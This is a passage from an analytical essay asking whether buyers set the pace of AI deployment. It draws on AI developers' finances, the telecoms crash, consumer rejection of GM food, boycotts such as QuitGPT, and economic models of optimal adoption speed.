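Customers can cut their spending sharply without greatly reducing a developer's value, as long as investors think they will come back. But that value can collapse before any customers leave if investors stop expecting growth.

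Developers also have to order computing power long before they know who will use it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company would lose customers to competitors if it ordered too little and might be unable to pay if it ordered too much. He said the company planned around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts.

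That cautious rule ties investment to demand. But competition encourages developers to build sooner, because one that waits for sales may lose them to one that didn't wait. Google and Meta can also pay for AI out of their advertising profits, so weak AI sales would take longer to restrain them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and owe

Anthropic has published its accounts since it filed to sell shares in October 2026. Its figures below come from those filings, as reported by Rijo, EconoTimes and Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come mostly from leaks reported by Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* and Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

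| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.57 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Cash flow | +$3.9 billion from operations, first half of 2026 | −$45 billion, forecast for all of 2026 |
| Reserves | $122 billion, before a share sale that raised $81 billion | $130 billion |
| Purchase and lease commitments | $900.9 billion | No filing |

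Anthropic is close to covering its costs. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and it attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented on short commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Nolan explains that $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of the year was an accounting charge for the increased value of convertible notes.

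OpenAI depends much more on investors' patience. According to leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion.

Most of Anthropic's risk comes from its spending commitments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Its customers have committed to far less. In June, they had contracted for about $10.8 billion in revenue that Anthropic had not yet earned, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

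### How long Anthropic could last without growth

These figures allow a rough estimate of how long Anthropic could keep its commitments if its sales stopped growing. At the third-quarter rate, revenue would be $67.8 billion a year. In the second quarter, costs other than computing power and non-cash items were about $3.8 billion, or $15 billion a year. That leaves $53 billion a year for computing power.

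Anthropic's commitments require it to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. After the first year, it would owe an average of $117 billion a year. If its sales stayed flat, it would fall short by $18 billion in the first year and $64 billion a year after that.

| Assumption | Shortfall in first year | Yearly shortfall after that | Reserves run out |
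|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sales, without the money from the share sale | $18 billion | $64 billion | Spring 2029 |
| Flat sales, with that money | $18 billion | $64 billion | Summer 2030 |
| Sales a fifth lower, with that money | $31 billion | $78 billion | End of 2029 |

Even without any growth, Anthropic could keep up its contract payments for almost four years. Permanently losing a fifth of its sales would shorten that period by only about eight months. Anthropic depends more on adding new sales than on keeping current ones because its contracts for later years are so large compared with current revenue.

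The estimate leaves out taxes and new borrowing, and assumes that Anthropic itself received all the money from the share sale. It also assumes that the company would pay every bill until its reserves ran out, though managers would surely act sooner. Tully calculates that about 70 per cent of the major contracts by value can't be cancelled, but some of the others can. Inter Capital describes a deal for SpaceX's computing clusters, worth $1.25 billion a month, that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Late construction would also postpone some payments because, as Sean notes, suppliers are paid only as they deliver the capacity.

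If Anthropic froze its spending at the third-quarter level, it could continue almost indefinitely, because it would have made an operating profit that quarter without the donation charges, which used no cash. But it has already contracted to increase its spending, which limits how long it can continue.

With commitments like these, weak demand may even speed up deployment at first. Suppose a developer has to pay for 100 units of capacity and customers want only 80 at the current price. The developer saves very little by leaving the other 20 idle, so it may as well cut prices until customers use them, or use them for its own research.

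### Research that no customer ordered

Developers are among the heaviest users of their own models. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. Using AI in a laboratory is as much deployment as using it in a call centre, but in the laboratory the developer, not its customers, decides how much to use.

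Anthropic's engineers now ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. This may not mean eight times as much progress, but the company expects the trend to continue. It describes a possible future stage, "closing the loop", in which AI agents build and train models themselves, so that Claude could continuously improve its later versions. In its November filing, quoted by Rijo, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

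Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads closing the loop as the core of Anthropic's business plan. By his account, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow its most advanced work on its own and supports a slowdown only if the whole industry takes part. These are Mowshowitz's interpretations, but the second resembles what Amodei had written a month earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei argued that developers must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up AI research. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but said that limits on the rate of progress would need coordination between companies, some of it with government support.

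Anthropic has since gone a little further on its own. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using its most advanced new models to improve future ones. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* reports that Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Amodei proposed these limits for safety reasons, not because customers had lost interest. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. Rothbard's objection that producers obey consumers only by choice therefore applies to slowing down as well as speeding up.

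Shareholders have little power to overrule such choices. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust without a financial stake chooses a majority of the board. Investors who think Anthropic is moving at the wrong speed can sell their shares or refuse to buy more, but they can't outvote the founders.

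Customers still affect internal research indirectly, because the money for it must come from sales or from investors who expect sales. A developer with $200 billion in reserves can continue that research for years after its customers lose interest, but the reserves would eventually run out.

### Pressure from investors

Investors' expectations depend partly on what buyers do. Investors place a high value on AI companies largely because sales have grown fast, and two or three years of disappointing sales would change their minds. In the valuation example, lower expected growth cut the value of the business by 29 per cent, and a higher required return brought the total loss to 44 per cent. The developer would then have to give up a larger share of the company for each dollar it raised, and projects that had looked profitable would no longer be worth starting.

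Large fixed commitments make this pressure stronger once it arrives. A company with few obligations can wait out a slump, but Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus, quoted by Kahn, that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay what it owes. If the cloud providers that build data centres for Anthropic doubted that it could pay, they would have to reconsider their plans, and so would their chip suppliers. On this view, consumers do control the speed of AI, but with a delay, which is no more an objection to their control than the wait between elections is to voters' control.

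OpenAI's situation is now a test of this argument. Forlini reports that at the end of November 2026 the company's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 per cent below its own expectations. It was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation. The day after the news broke, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12 per cent. Nvidia's fell 8 per cent, though Forlini also links that fall to its chief executive's appearance before a Senate committee.

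Investors reacted quickly, but OpenAI has given little sign of slowing down. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that the company expects to use up another $40 billion in 2027, only a ninth less than in 2026. At that rate, its reserves would last about three years. Capital isn't yet expensive for it either. *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026) gives the company's reduced valuation as $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, OpenAI would raise its $20 billion by selling 1.6 per cent of the company.

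Two months of flat revenue at OpenAI is also weak evidence of falling demand for AI. According to the reports, revenue was flat because GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model, was poorly received, and Google's newest model was gaining users at the same time. Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares that same November. Investors may be moving money from one developer to another, which would put pressure on OpenAI without slowing AI. A proper test of the sixth premise would require sales to fall below expectations across the industry for a year or more.

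### The telecoms boom

Telecoms companies faced such a test around 2000. In the late 1990s they laid vast amounts of fibre-optic cable across the United States, encouraged by a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, which would mean more than twelvefold growth each year. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T estimated that traffic was only doubling each year.

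Companies kept raising their investment for about two more years. Then investors stopped lending, and the industry cut its capital spending by roughly half. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest network owners, went bankrupt in 2002. Shares in Corning, which made the fibre, fell from over $100 to little more than $1. Customer demand for the internet had kept growing quickly, but not as quickly as the companies needed.

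This supports the sixth premise, since suppliers did eventually slow down when sales fell short of expectations. But the crash did not slow the internet's spread into homes. The cables were still in the ground, and new owners who had bought them cheaply could charge less. About 3 per cent of American adults had broadband at home in the middle of 2000, and about 40 per cent had it by early 2006.

AI developers may leave less behind than fibre companies did. Fibre can last for decades, whereas AI chips become outdated within several years, and research stops producing better models when nobody funds it. A similar crash in AI would probably slow the development of better models more than the use of existing ones. Companies could run existing models cheaply on the spare chips, and anyone could keep using the open-weight ones.

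### How long the delay could be

How long a fall in demand takes to slow deployment depends partly on contracts. Anthropic now offers discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. The more customers accept, the longer any fall in demand will take to affect its revenue. Managers and investors then have to decide whether the fall is temporary. OpenAI's investors became wary within a couple of months, while telecoms companies ignored contrary evidence for about two years.

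A developer that decides to slow down still receives the computing capacity it has already ordered. Suppose it has 100 units, retires 20 each year and has ordered 40 more for each of the next three years. If demand falls today and the developer orders nothing more, its capacity still grows to 160 units by the end of the third year and doesn't return to 100 until the end of the sixth.

A developer that runs short of money could shorten this delay by cancelling what it can, and one with reserves like Anthropic's could lengthen it. If buyers across the market lost interest in AI in January 2027, developers might cut their plans for new data centres within a year or two. But many of the data centres they had already ordered would still open in 2028 and 2029, and their owners would have good reason to fill them at whatever price customers would pay.

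## When buyers refused a technology

Buyers have sometimes rejected technologies despite heavy investment in them. The American company Monsanto withdrew a genetically modified (GM) potato after six years on the market. It also sold off a hormone that makes cows give more milk, fourteen years after launching it. European supermarkets almost entirely stopped stocking GM food. These are the best cases for the claim that buyers set the pace of deployment, although supermarkets, campaigners and governments did much of what people remember consumers doing.

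### Genetically modified food in Europe

British shoppers bought GM food at first. In February 1996, the supermarket chains Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling a tomato paste labelled as made from GM tomatoes, at a lower price per gram than ordinary paste. According to *The Case of the FLAVR SAVR Tomato* (Bruening and Lyons, 2000), the two chains had sold more than 1.8 million cans by early 1999, and in many stores the GM paste initially sold as well as ordinary paste or better.

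Later that year, American soya arrived in Europe unlabelled, with GM and ordinary beans mixed together. British consumers had just learned that mad cow disease could probably infect people, and had little trust left in official assurances about food. In August 1998, the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory, a claim that other scientists disputed. Sales of the tomato paste fell that autumn. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against GM food, and newspapers called it "Frankenstein food". Iceland, a frozen-food chain, had removed GM ingredients from its own products in May 1998, and Sainsbury's, Tesco and the other large chains followed in 1999.

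In *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004), the sociologist Rachel Schurman attributes much of the campaigners' success to the structure of the food industry. A few chains sold most of Britain's groceries and competed for customers' trust, so once one advertised itself as GM-free, the others had good reason to follow. Supermarkets saved very little by using GM ingredients and risked losing all of a worried shopper's weekly grocery spending to a competitor.

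Governments then made it hard for GM food to return. The European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. Since April 2004 it has required a label on food in which more than 0.9 per cent of any ingredient is GM, and most manufacturers changed their recipes rather than use the label.

Consumers would probably have refused less GM food than supermarkets did. In *Do Consumers Really Refuse to Buy Genetically Modified Food?* (2004), Charles Noussair, Stéphane Robin and Bernard Ruffieux had French shoppers bid real money for food with and without GM ingredients. About 35 per cent would not buy the GM version at any price, 42 per cent would buy it if it was cheap enough, and 23 per cent didn't mind. Almost two-thirds were therefore possible customers, yet European supermarkets responded to consumers' varying reluctance by selling hardly any GM food.

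That refusal did not extend to GM animal feed, which shoppers couldn't see. European law requires no label on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed, and Europe imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mostly GM and mostly for animals. Farmers elsewhere also kept planting GM crops, which covered about 12 per cent of the world's cropland by 2015, according to Choices' *Experiences and Prospects of Genetically Engineered Crops*.

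### Milk from cows given growth hormone

The US Food and Drug Administration approved rbST, a synthetic growth hormone for dairy cows, in November 1993, and Monsanto began selling it three months later. Injections raised a cow's milk output by around 10 to 15 per cent. The agency judged the milk safe and required no label, but it let dairies label their own milk as coming from untreated cows. No practical test could tell the two kinds of milk apart, so those labels relied on farmers' written promises.

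Many Americans told pollsters that the hormone worried them, but they went on drinking milk. In *Consumer Acceptance of Biotechnology* (1998), Lorna Aldrich and Noel Blisard of the Department of Agriculture found no noticeable change in total consumption. Some shoppers did pay extra for milk labeled hormone-free, as Tirtha Dhar and Jeremy Foltz showed in *Milk by Any Other Name* (2005), using supermarket sales from twelve cities.

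The large retailers moved much later. Kroger and Starbucks announced in 2007 that they would switch to milk from untreated cows, and Walmart did the same for its store brand in March 2008. That August, Monsanto agreed to sell the hormone business to Eli Lilly for $300 million. In the Department of Agriculture's surveys, the share of dairy cows receiving the hormone fell from about 22 per cent in 2002 to 17 per cent in 2007 and 15 per cent in 2014.

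American shoppers' purchases mattered more in this case than in any of the other food cases, but the change took about fourteen years. Even then, use of the hormone fell by only a third between 2002 and 2014. (Canada and the European Union kept it out by law, partly because it harmed cows' health.) Shoppers who cared had influence out of proportion to their numbers because dairies pool milk from many farms. A dairy that wants the label often finds it easier to ask every farm to stop using the hormone than to run two separate supplies, so a minority of its customers can change the milk that all of them get.

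### The NewLeaf potato

Monsanto's NewLeaf potato carried a bacterial gene that made the plant poisonous to the Colorado potato beetle, so farmers could spray less. American farmers planted 10,000 acres of it in 1996 and about 50,000 in 1999, out of roughly a million acres of potatoes, according to Kilman (2000) in *The Wall Street Journal*. Then McDonald's and other fast-food chains quietly told their suppliers to stop using it. J.R. Simplot, a major supplier of McDonald's fries, passed the instruction on to its farmers, and Frito-Lay did the same for its crisps. One of the country's largest growers stopped growing the variety, which had been a fifth of his crop, after Procter & Gamble asked how soon he could supply only conventional potatoes for Pringles.

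NewLeaf then collapsed within two years. *Monsanto drops its biotech potato* reports that output fell by about 80 per cent in 2000, while *Where did Monsatan's potatoes go*, a newspaper report copied on the campaign site GMWatch, says acreage shrank by roughly half. Monsanto stopped selling the seed in 2001.

Fast-food customers had not refused NewLeaf fries, because nobody told them which fries they were eating. According to Kilman, most food executives thought the technology was safe but knew that many customers disliked the idea. They acted on a forecast that may have been wrong. In *Marketing GM Foods* (2002), Peter Phillips and David Corkindale describe how Monsanto openly sold fresh GM potatoes in 1999 on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where pesticide runoff from potato fields had killed fish. Shoppers bought the whole crop and paid extra for it. The next year McCain, the world's largest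 maker of frozen potato products, announced that it would stop buying GM potatoes because it expected consumers to resist them.

Farmers had their own reasons for losing interest. A glut had made potatoes cheap, and Grist reported that many growers found the seed too expensive. A former manager at Monsanto's potato subsidiary blamed the buyers instead, telling a Maine newspaper that farmers "weren't buying it because their customers wouldn't buy it" (CropChoice).

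Food companies could drop NewLeaf easily because about 95 per cent of American potatoes were still conventional. The same critics opposed GM soybeans in the same years, but these were much harder and more expensive to remove because they already made up half the soybean crop and went into many more foods. By 2014, GM ingredients were in about 80 per cent of American packaged food, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Food makers begin ousting GMOs from products* (2014).

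PotatoPro's *Idaho growers eye BASF's new GM potato* reported that in 2011 processors were still asking an Idaho grower to certify that his fields were free of the NewLeaf gene. Simplot later developed a GM potato that bruises less, and McDonald's and Frito-Lay said they had no plans to use it (Robinson). American farmers had nonetheless harvested more than 40 million pounds of such potatoes by 2017, according to the USDA Economic Research Service (2017), though that is less than a thousandth of a single year's crop.

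### 3D television

Buyers rejected 3D television without an organised campaign. Manufacturers launched it in 2010, a few months after the film *Avatar*, but viewers had to wear special glasses and found little to watch. The sports network ESPN closed its 3D channel in 2013. According to the research firm NPD, 3D sets fell from 23 per cent of American television sales in 2013 to 8 per cent in 2016. LG and Sony, the last big manufacturers still offering 3D, dropped it in 2017.

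This is good evidence for the sixth premise, that suppliers slow down when demand weakens. But the suppliers took seven years, partly because they had built 3D into their better sets and so sold it to many people who only wanted a good television. Dropping 3D also lost them no business, because customers who ignored it bought sets with sharper pictures.

### What boycotts do to sales

In early 2003, American commentators called for a boycott of French wine because France opposed the invasion of Iraq. In *Consumer Boycotts* (2009), Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie estimated from supermarket sales that the boycott cut weekly sales by 26 per cent at its peak and by 13 per cent over the six months it lasted. In *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003* (2007), Orley Ashenfelter, Stephen Ciccarella and Howard Shatz found no effect after allowing for two other causes of the drop. French wine sells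 especially well at Christmas, so its sales fall every new year, and they had already been declining for some time.

More recent boycotts have varied as widely in their effects. Jura Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that sales of the beer Bud Light were about 28 per cent lower in the three months after conservatives began boycotting it in April 2023, and stayed low afterwards. Drinkers could buy a nearly identical beer from the same shelf. The same researchers studied Goya, a food company whose chief executive had praised President Trump in 2020. Trump's supporters responded to calls for a boycott by buying more, and sales rose by 22 per cent before returning to normal within three weeks.

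A boycott can also work without reducing sales. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott drew a lot of media attention and when their reputation or sales were already declining. Executives who fear for their company's reputation may concede before many customers have left, as the food companies did over NewLeaf. But they have no reason to concede more than it takes to end the bad publicity, and that concession may have nothing to do with how fast they deploy a technology.

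### Conditions for an effective refusal

The food refusals succeeded where someone with buying power could identify the technology, an ordinary version was easy to get, a few companies controlled access to customers, and each person gave up little by refusing. AI meets these conditions unevenly:

| Condition | NewLeaf potato | ChatGPT | AI that handles insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers can see the technology | Diners couldn't, but food companies could | Yes | Rarely |
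| There is a close substitute without it | Ordinary potatoes | For some tasks, a search engine or one's own effort | An insurer that relies on staff, if a customer can find one |
| A few companies can shut it out | Yes, and they did | Apple and Google control phone apps, but both sell AI | The insurer could, but it chose the AI |
| Refusing costs each person little | Yes | Usually, if she moves to another chatbot | She has to change insurer |

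How much a refusal slows deployment depends most on what buyers choose instead. A restaurant that gave up NewLeaf potatoes bought ones without the new gene, so it stopped using the technology. Someone who gives up ChatGPT can most easily switch to Claude or Gemini, and would still be using AI.

AI also lacks gatekeepers with a reason to keep it out. British supermarkets could make themselves look trustworthy by banning an ingredient that earned them nothing, whereas the companies that control phones, browsers and office software hope to make money from AI. Schools, publishers and professional bodies are freer to refuse it, but each controls only a small part of the market.

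### Duolingo's "AI-first" announcement

In April 2025, Luis von Ahn, the chief executive of the language-learning app Duolingo, told staff that the company would be "AI-first" and would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Users protested on social media, and some posted videos of themselves deleting the app. Most of them used it for free and could switch to one of several other language apps, though leaving meant losing their "streak", the number of days in a row they had practised.

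Von Ahn later acknowledged that the backlash had held user growth near the bottom of the company's forecast range for that quarter, but daily users were still about 40 per cent higher than a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2025, Duolingo (2025) reported 36 per cent more daily users and 41 per cent more revenue, and paying subscribers rose 34 per cent to 11.5 million, according to Game Industry Library's *Duolingo*.

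Duolingo's growth has since slowed. Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo* gives 58.7 million daily users for the second quarter of 2026, up 23 per cent. Revenue rose 18 per cent, but bookings, which include subscriptions paid in advance, rose only 8 per cent. The percentages exaggerate the slowdown in users because the company was growing from a larger base. It added about 13 million daily users in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and 11 million in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

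Some of the missing users may have left Duolingo in protest over AI, but the timing doesn't fit well, since a boycott should have done most of its damage in the first months. Management says it deliberately put attracting users ahead of earning money from them, according to StockStory's *DUOL Q3 Deep Dive* (2025). Other users may have stopped learning languages, and so left Duolingo, because AI translates well enough for them.

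Von Ahn responded that he had given too little context and that AI would not replace Duolingo's permanent staff. Within days of the announcement, Duolingo had released 148 new courses built with AI, and it kept them.

### The 2026 campaign to leave ChatGPT

The QuitGPT campaign began in January 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. Critics were already angry that OpenAI president Greg Brockman had reportedly given $25 million to a group supporting President Trump, and that the company was putting ads in ChatGPT. At the end of February, OpenAI agreed to supply the Department of War. Anthropic had just refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

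The first figures looked dramatic. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported Sensor Tower's estimate that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. Figures from TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), ICT Business' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time* and Sensor Tower (2026) cover the following months:

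| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| American uninstalls of ChatGPT, 28 February | Up 295% in a day |
| American daily users of ChatGPT, after the first weekend | Down 2% on the previous week |
| ChatGPT's monthly app users worldwide, May | 1 billion, up 62% in a year |
| Claude's monthly app users worldwide, second quarter | 56 million, up 640% in a year |
| Hours spent on all generative AI apps, first half of 2026 | 36 billion (projected), up from 17.2 billion a year earlier |

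A surge in uninstalls can look large because few people delete an app on a normal day. The later figures measure worldwide growth over a whole year, so they could hide a loss of American users in March. But any such loss was too small to stop ChatGPT from reaching its billionth user two months later.

The campaign claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but this included people who had only shared a message or registered on its website, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*. If all 1.5 million had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost 3 per cent of the 50 million subscribers that Dazed reports it had in late February. It would also have lost $90 million a quarter, less than 1 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

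OpenAI routinely loses far more customers than that. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), a study of card payments by 174 million American consumers, found that the major providers kept only 20 to 45 per cent of their paying customers from one year to the next. Even if it kept 45 per cent, a company with 50 million subscribers would lose more than two million in an average month. Some move to a rival, and others presumably go back to a free version, which card records can't show.

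Not everyone who tried Claude did so in protest. DesignRush's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Pentagon Divide and Its Impact on Agency AI Strategy* notes that ChatGPT's share of chatbot visits had already fallen from 87 to about 65 per cent during 2025. Researchers on French wine are divided over the same problem of earlier trends. Americans who used ChatGPT and installed Claude in the first quarter of 2026 spent only 5 per cent less time on ChatGPT a month later, so most of them had apparently added Claude as a second assistant.

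Most of those who did leave had another chatbot to go to. The actor Mark Ruffalo, who promoted the campaign, suggested that people look for AI services closer to their values (Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*). In the survey of 237 people (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026), 11 of the 14 who had made Claude their main assistant came from ChatGPT. Egan and colleagues estimate that consumers' preference for a particular provider is much weaker than their preference for AI overall. If so, a boycott of one company is easy to join but does little to reduce AI use.

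OpenAI kept the contract, but the campaign did win a concession. Altman promised additional safeguards against the use of OpenAI's technology to spy on American citizens, though TechSpot thought they left obvious loopholes. As King's findings would suggest, OpenAI conceded on the issue that had brought it bad publicity, after a few days of heavy coverage and when its market share was already falling.

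### Refusing AI at the counter

Customers have slowed AI more successfully where they deal with it directly. By August 2025, Taco Bell was using AI to take orders at more than 500 drive-throughs. Customers complained about its mistakes, and some sabotaged it, including one who ordered 18,000 cups of water. The chain's head of technology told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company was reconsidering where to use the system and that employees might take orders better at busy restaurants.

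The Taco Bell case met most of the conditions for an effective refusal. Customers could hear that they were talking to a machine, staff could take the order instead, and anyone could drive to another restaurant. One company controlled all the drive-throughs. But customers objected to AI that worked badly, and a better system would remove much of their reason to complain.

### Disclosure and "human-made" labels

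People can refuse AI in a sales call or a novel only if someone tells them it is there. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues describe an experiment in which a financial company in Asia randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a person or from a chatbot with a realistic voice. The chatbot sold as much as experienced staff and four times as much as beginners when customers were not told it was a chatbot. Disclosing this at the start of the call reduced purchases by almost 80 per cent.

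These were real purchases, and the loss far exceeded the 23 per cent at which the firm in the earlier break-even example would be worse off for adopting AI. A company facing such a loss has a strong reason not to disclose that it uses AI, so disclosure may require a law, as GM food labelling did. The effect may also fade, because customers who had used AI before minded the disclosure less, and many more people have used it since 2019.

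Other experiments show less resistance. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson (2025) gave about 650 people the beginning of a short story written by ChatGPT, telling half of them that a human author had written it. Those who knew it came from AI rated it more predictable and less authentic, but they gave up just as much of their pay to read the ending. People's opinions of AI writing may therefore be a poor guide to what they will buy.

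Critics attacked the video game *ARC Raiders* for using AI to generate some of its characters' speech. Its page on Steam, the largest shop for computer games, disclosed the use of generative AI, as Steam requires. The game still sold more than 12 million copies within about three months of its release in October 2025. It might have sold more if actors had recorded every line, but few buyers refused it over its use of AI.

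Some sellers now advertise the absence of AI. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025, and the radio company iHeartMedia began promising listeners "guaranteed human" programmes. In *The next premium feature in tech might be the absence of AI*, Singh (2026) expects the absence of AI to become a selling point for software, as the absence of advertisements once did. Few people used the switch that turns AI off in Firefox, but a label on a book takes less effort to use because readers don't have to find a setting.

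Like the label on hormone-free milk, a human-made label depends on trust, because nobody can reliably tell from a finished text whether AI helped to write it. It is too early to know how much the new labels affect sales, but food offers a precedent. American sales of products with a non-GM label rose from $12.9 billion in 2012 to $21.2 billion in 2016, according to *Regulating Gene-Edited Crops* in Issues in Science and Technology. Most packaged food contained GM ingredients at the time, and shoppers could avoid them without persuading anyone else to do the same.

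## Whether the speed buyers choose is the speed people want

Even if all six premises held and AI spread exactly as fast as buyers wanted, that speed could still be wrong for the people who live with the result. A buyer considers what a product does for her, but the pace of AI also affects people who buy little or none of it.

### Harm to other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the buyer and seller. Suppose 100 firms can each install an AI agent this year or next. Having it a year early is worth between nothing and $100,000 to a firm, with the firms spread evenly over that range. Each early installation costs outsiders $30,000, perhaps because dismissed staff are all looking for work at once. Every firm installs the agent this year, since none of them pays that $30,000. But 30 of the firms gain less than $30,000 each, and the harm those 30 cause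 exceeds their combined gains by $450,000, so people as a whole would be better off if they had waited.

The other 70 firms were right to go ahead, so the best speed is slower than the one buyers choose but well above zero. External benefits have the opposite effect, so buyers would adopt too slowly if early users taught other firms something valuable. Anyone who thinks buyers adopt AI too fast therefore has to argue that adoption harms outsiders more than it benefits them.

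Personal use can also affect outsiders. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models people who rely on AI and gradually lose the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. Users consider only part of this loss, although other people also depend on someone noticing when something new has gone wrong. In the model, users therefore rely on AI more than is best for everyone. This result holds only if AI weakens people's skills, and a good AI tutor might strengthen them.

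### The value of waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology when nobody yet knows how harmful it is. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, such as mass unemployment or disinformation that harms democracy. The more capable the technology has become, the more damage a disaster does. Some sectors will also be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might not be able to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm pupils.

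Waiting has value because each year without a disaster makes one less likely. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet, and let λ be the yearly rate at which it would arrive. Then

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the probability that a disaster is coming, μ, starts at 20 per cent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive (λ = 0.05). After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt first, and the rest should follow as μ falls.

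The example also assumes that the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, that half the sectors using the new one can't switch back, and that yearly damage in a sector would be one to five times what it produces with the new technology. The model's equations then give these times, in years from when the two technologies are equally good:

| Yearly improvement of the new technology | First sector should adopt | Last sector should adopt | Last sector does adopt if firms ignore part of the harm |
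|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 18 | 43 | 31 |
| 3.8% | 9 | 59 | 40 |

In the last column, a firm bears only the square root of the damage, so damage of four times output costs the firm twice output. Private firms then complete adoption 12 to 19 years too early.

Adoption of the faster-improving technology should start sooner but take longer to reach every sector. The technology would do more damage if it went wrong, and its long-run benefits are so large that some years of delay would reduce them only slightly.

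Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, so one of the most harmful uses could come early. A tax on each sector, equal to the expected harm its firms ignore, would correct both the speed and the order. If a government can't set a separate tax for each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

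These times only illustrate the argument, since nobody knows how likely a disaster is or how much damage it would do. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology.

### Harms that only use reveals

Gans (2024) challenges that last assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his model, harms come to light only when people use the technology, and wider use makes discovering them more likely.

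Suppose full adoption of a technology brings a benefit worth 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it also does harm worth 4 in each. Adopting it in the first period loses 0.2 on average, because 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. By the end of that period, everyone knows whether it is harmful. They stop if it is and otherwise gain 1 in the second period, which adds 0.7 on average. Trying the technology is therefore worth 0.5 overall, even though society should expect to lose at first.

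If people couldn't stop using it, they would expect to lose another 0.2 in the second period, and full adoption would be a mistake. Whether full adoption is wise therefore depends largely on whether society can reverse it and whether researchers can find the harms without it. When harms appear only through use and adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that the chance to learn should make optimists more cautious but can make pessimists adopt a little sooner, to find out whether they are wrong.

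He is most convincing about harms that depend on how people behave. A laboratory test might find that AI makes pupils lazy but miss the new ways of learning they would discover over several years. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a test but damage public debate once millions of people use it. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption may help people learn, but add that it may also increase the risk.

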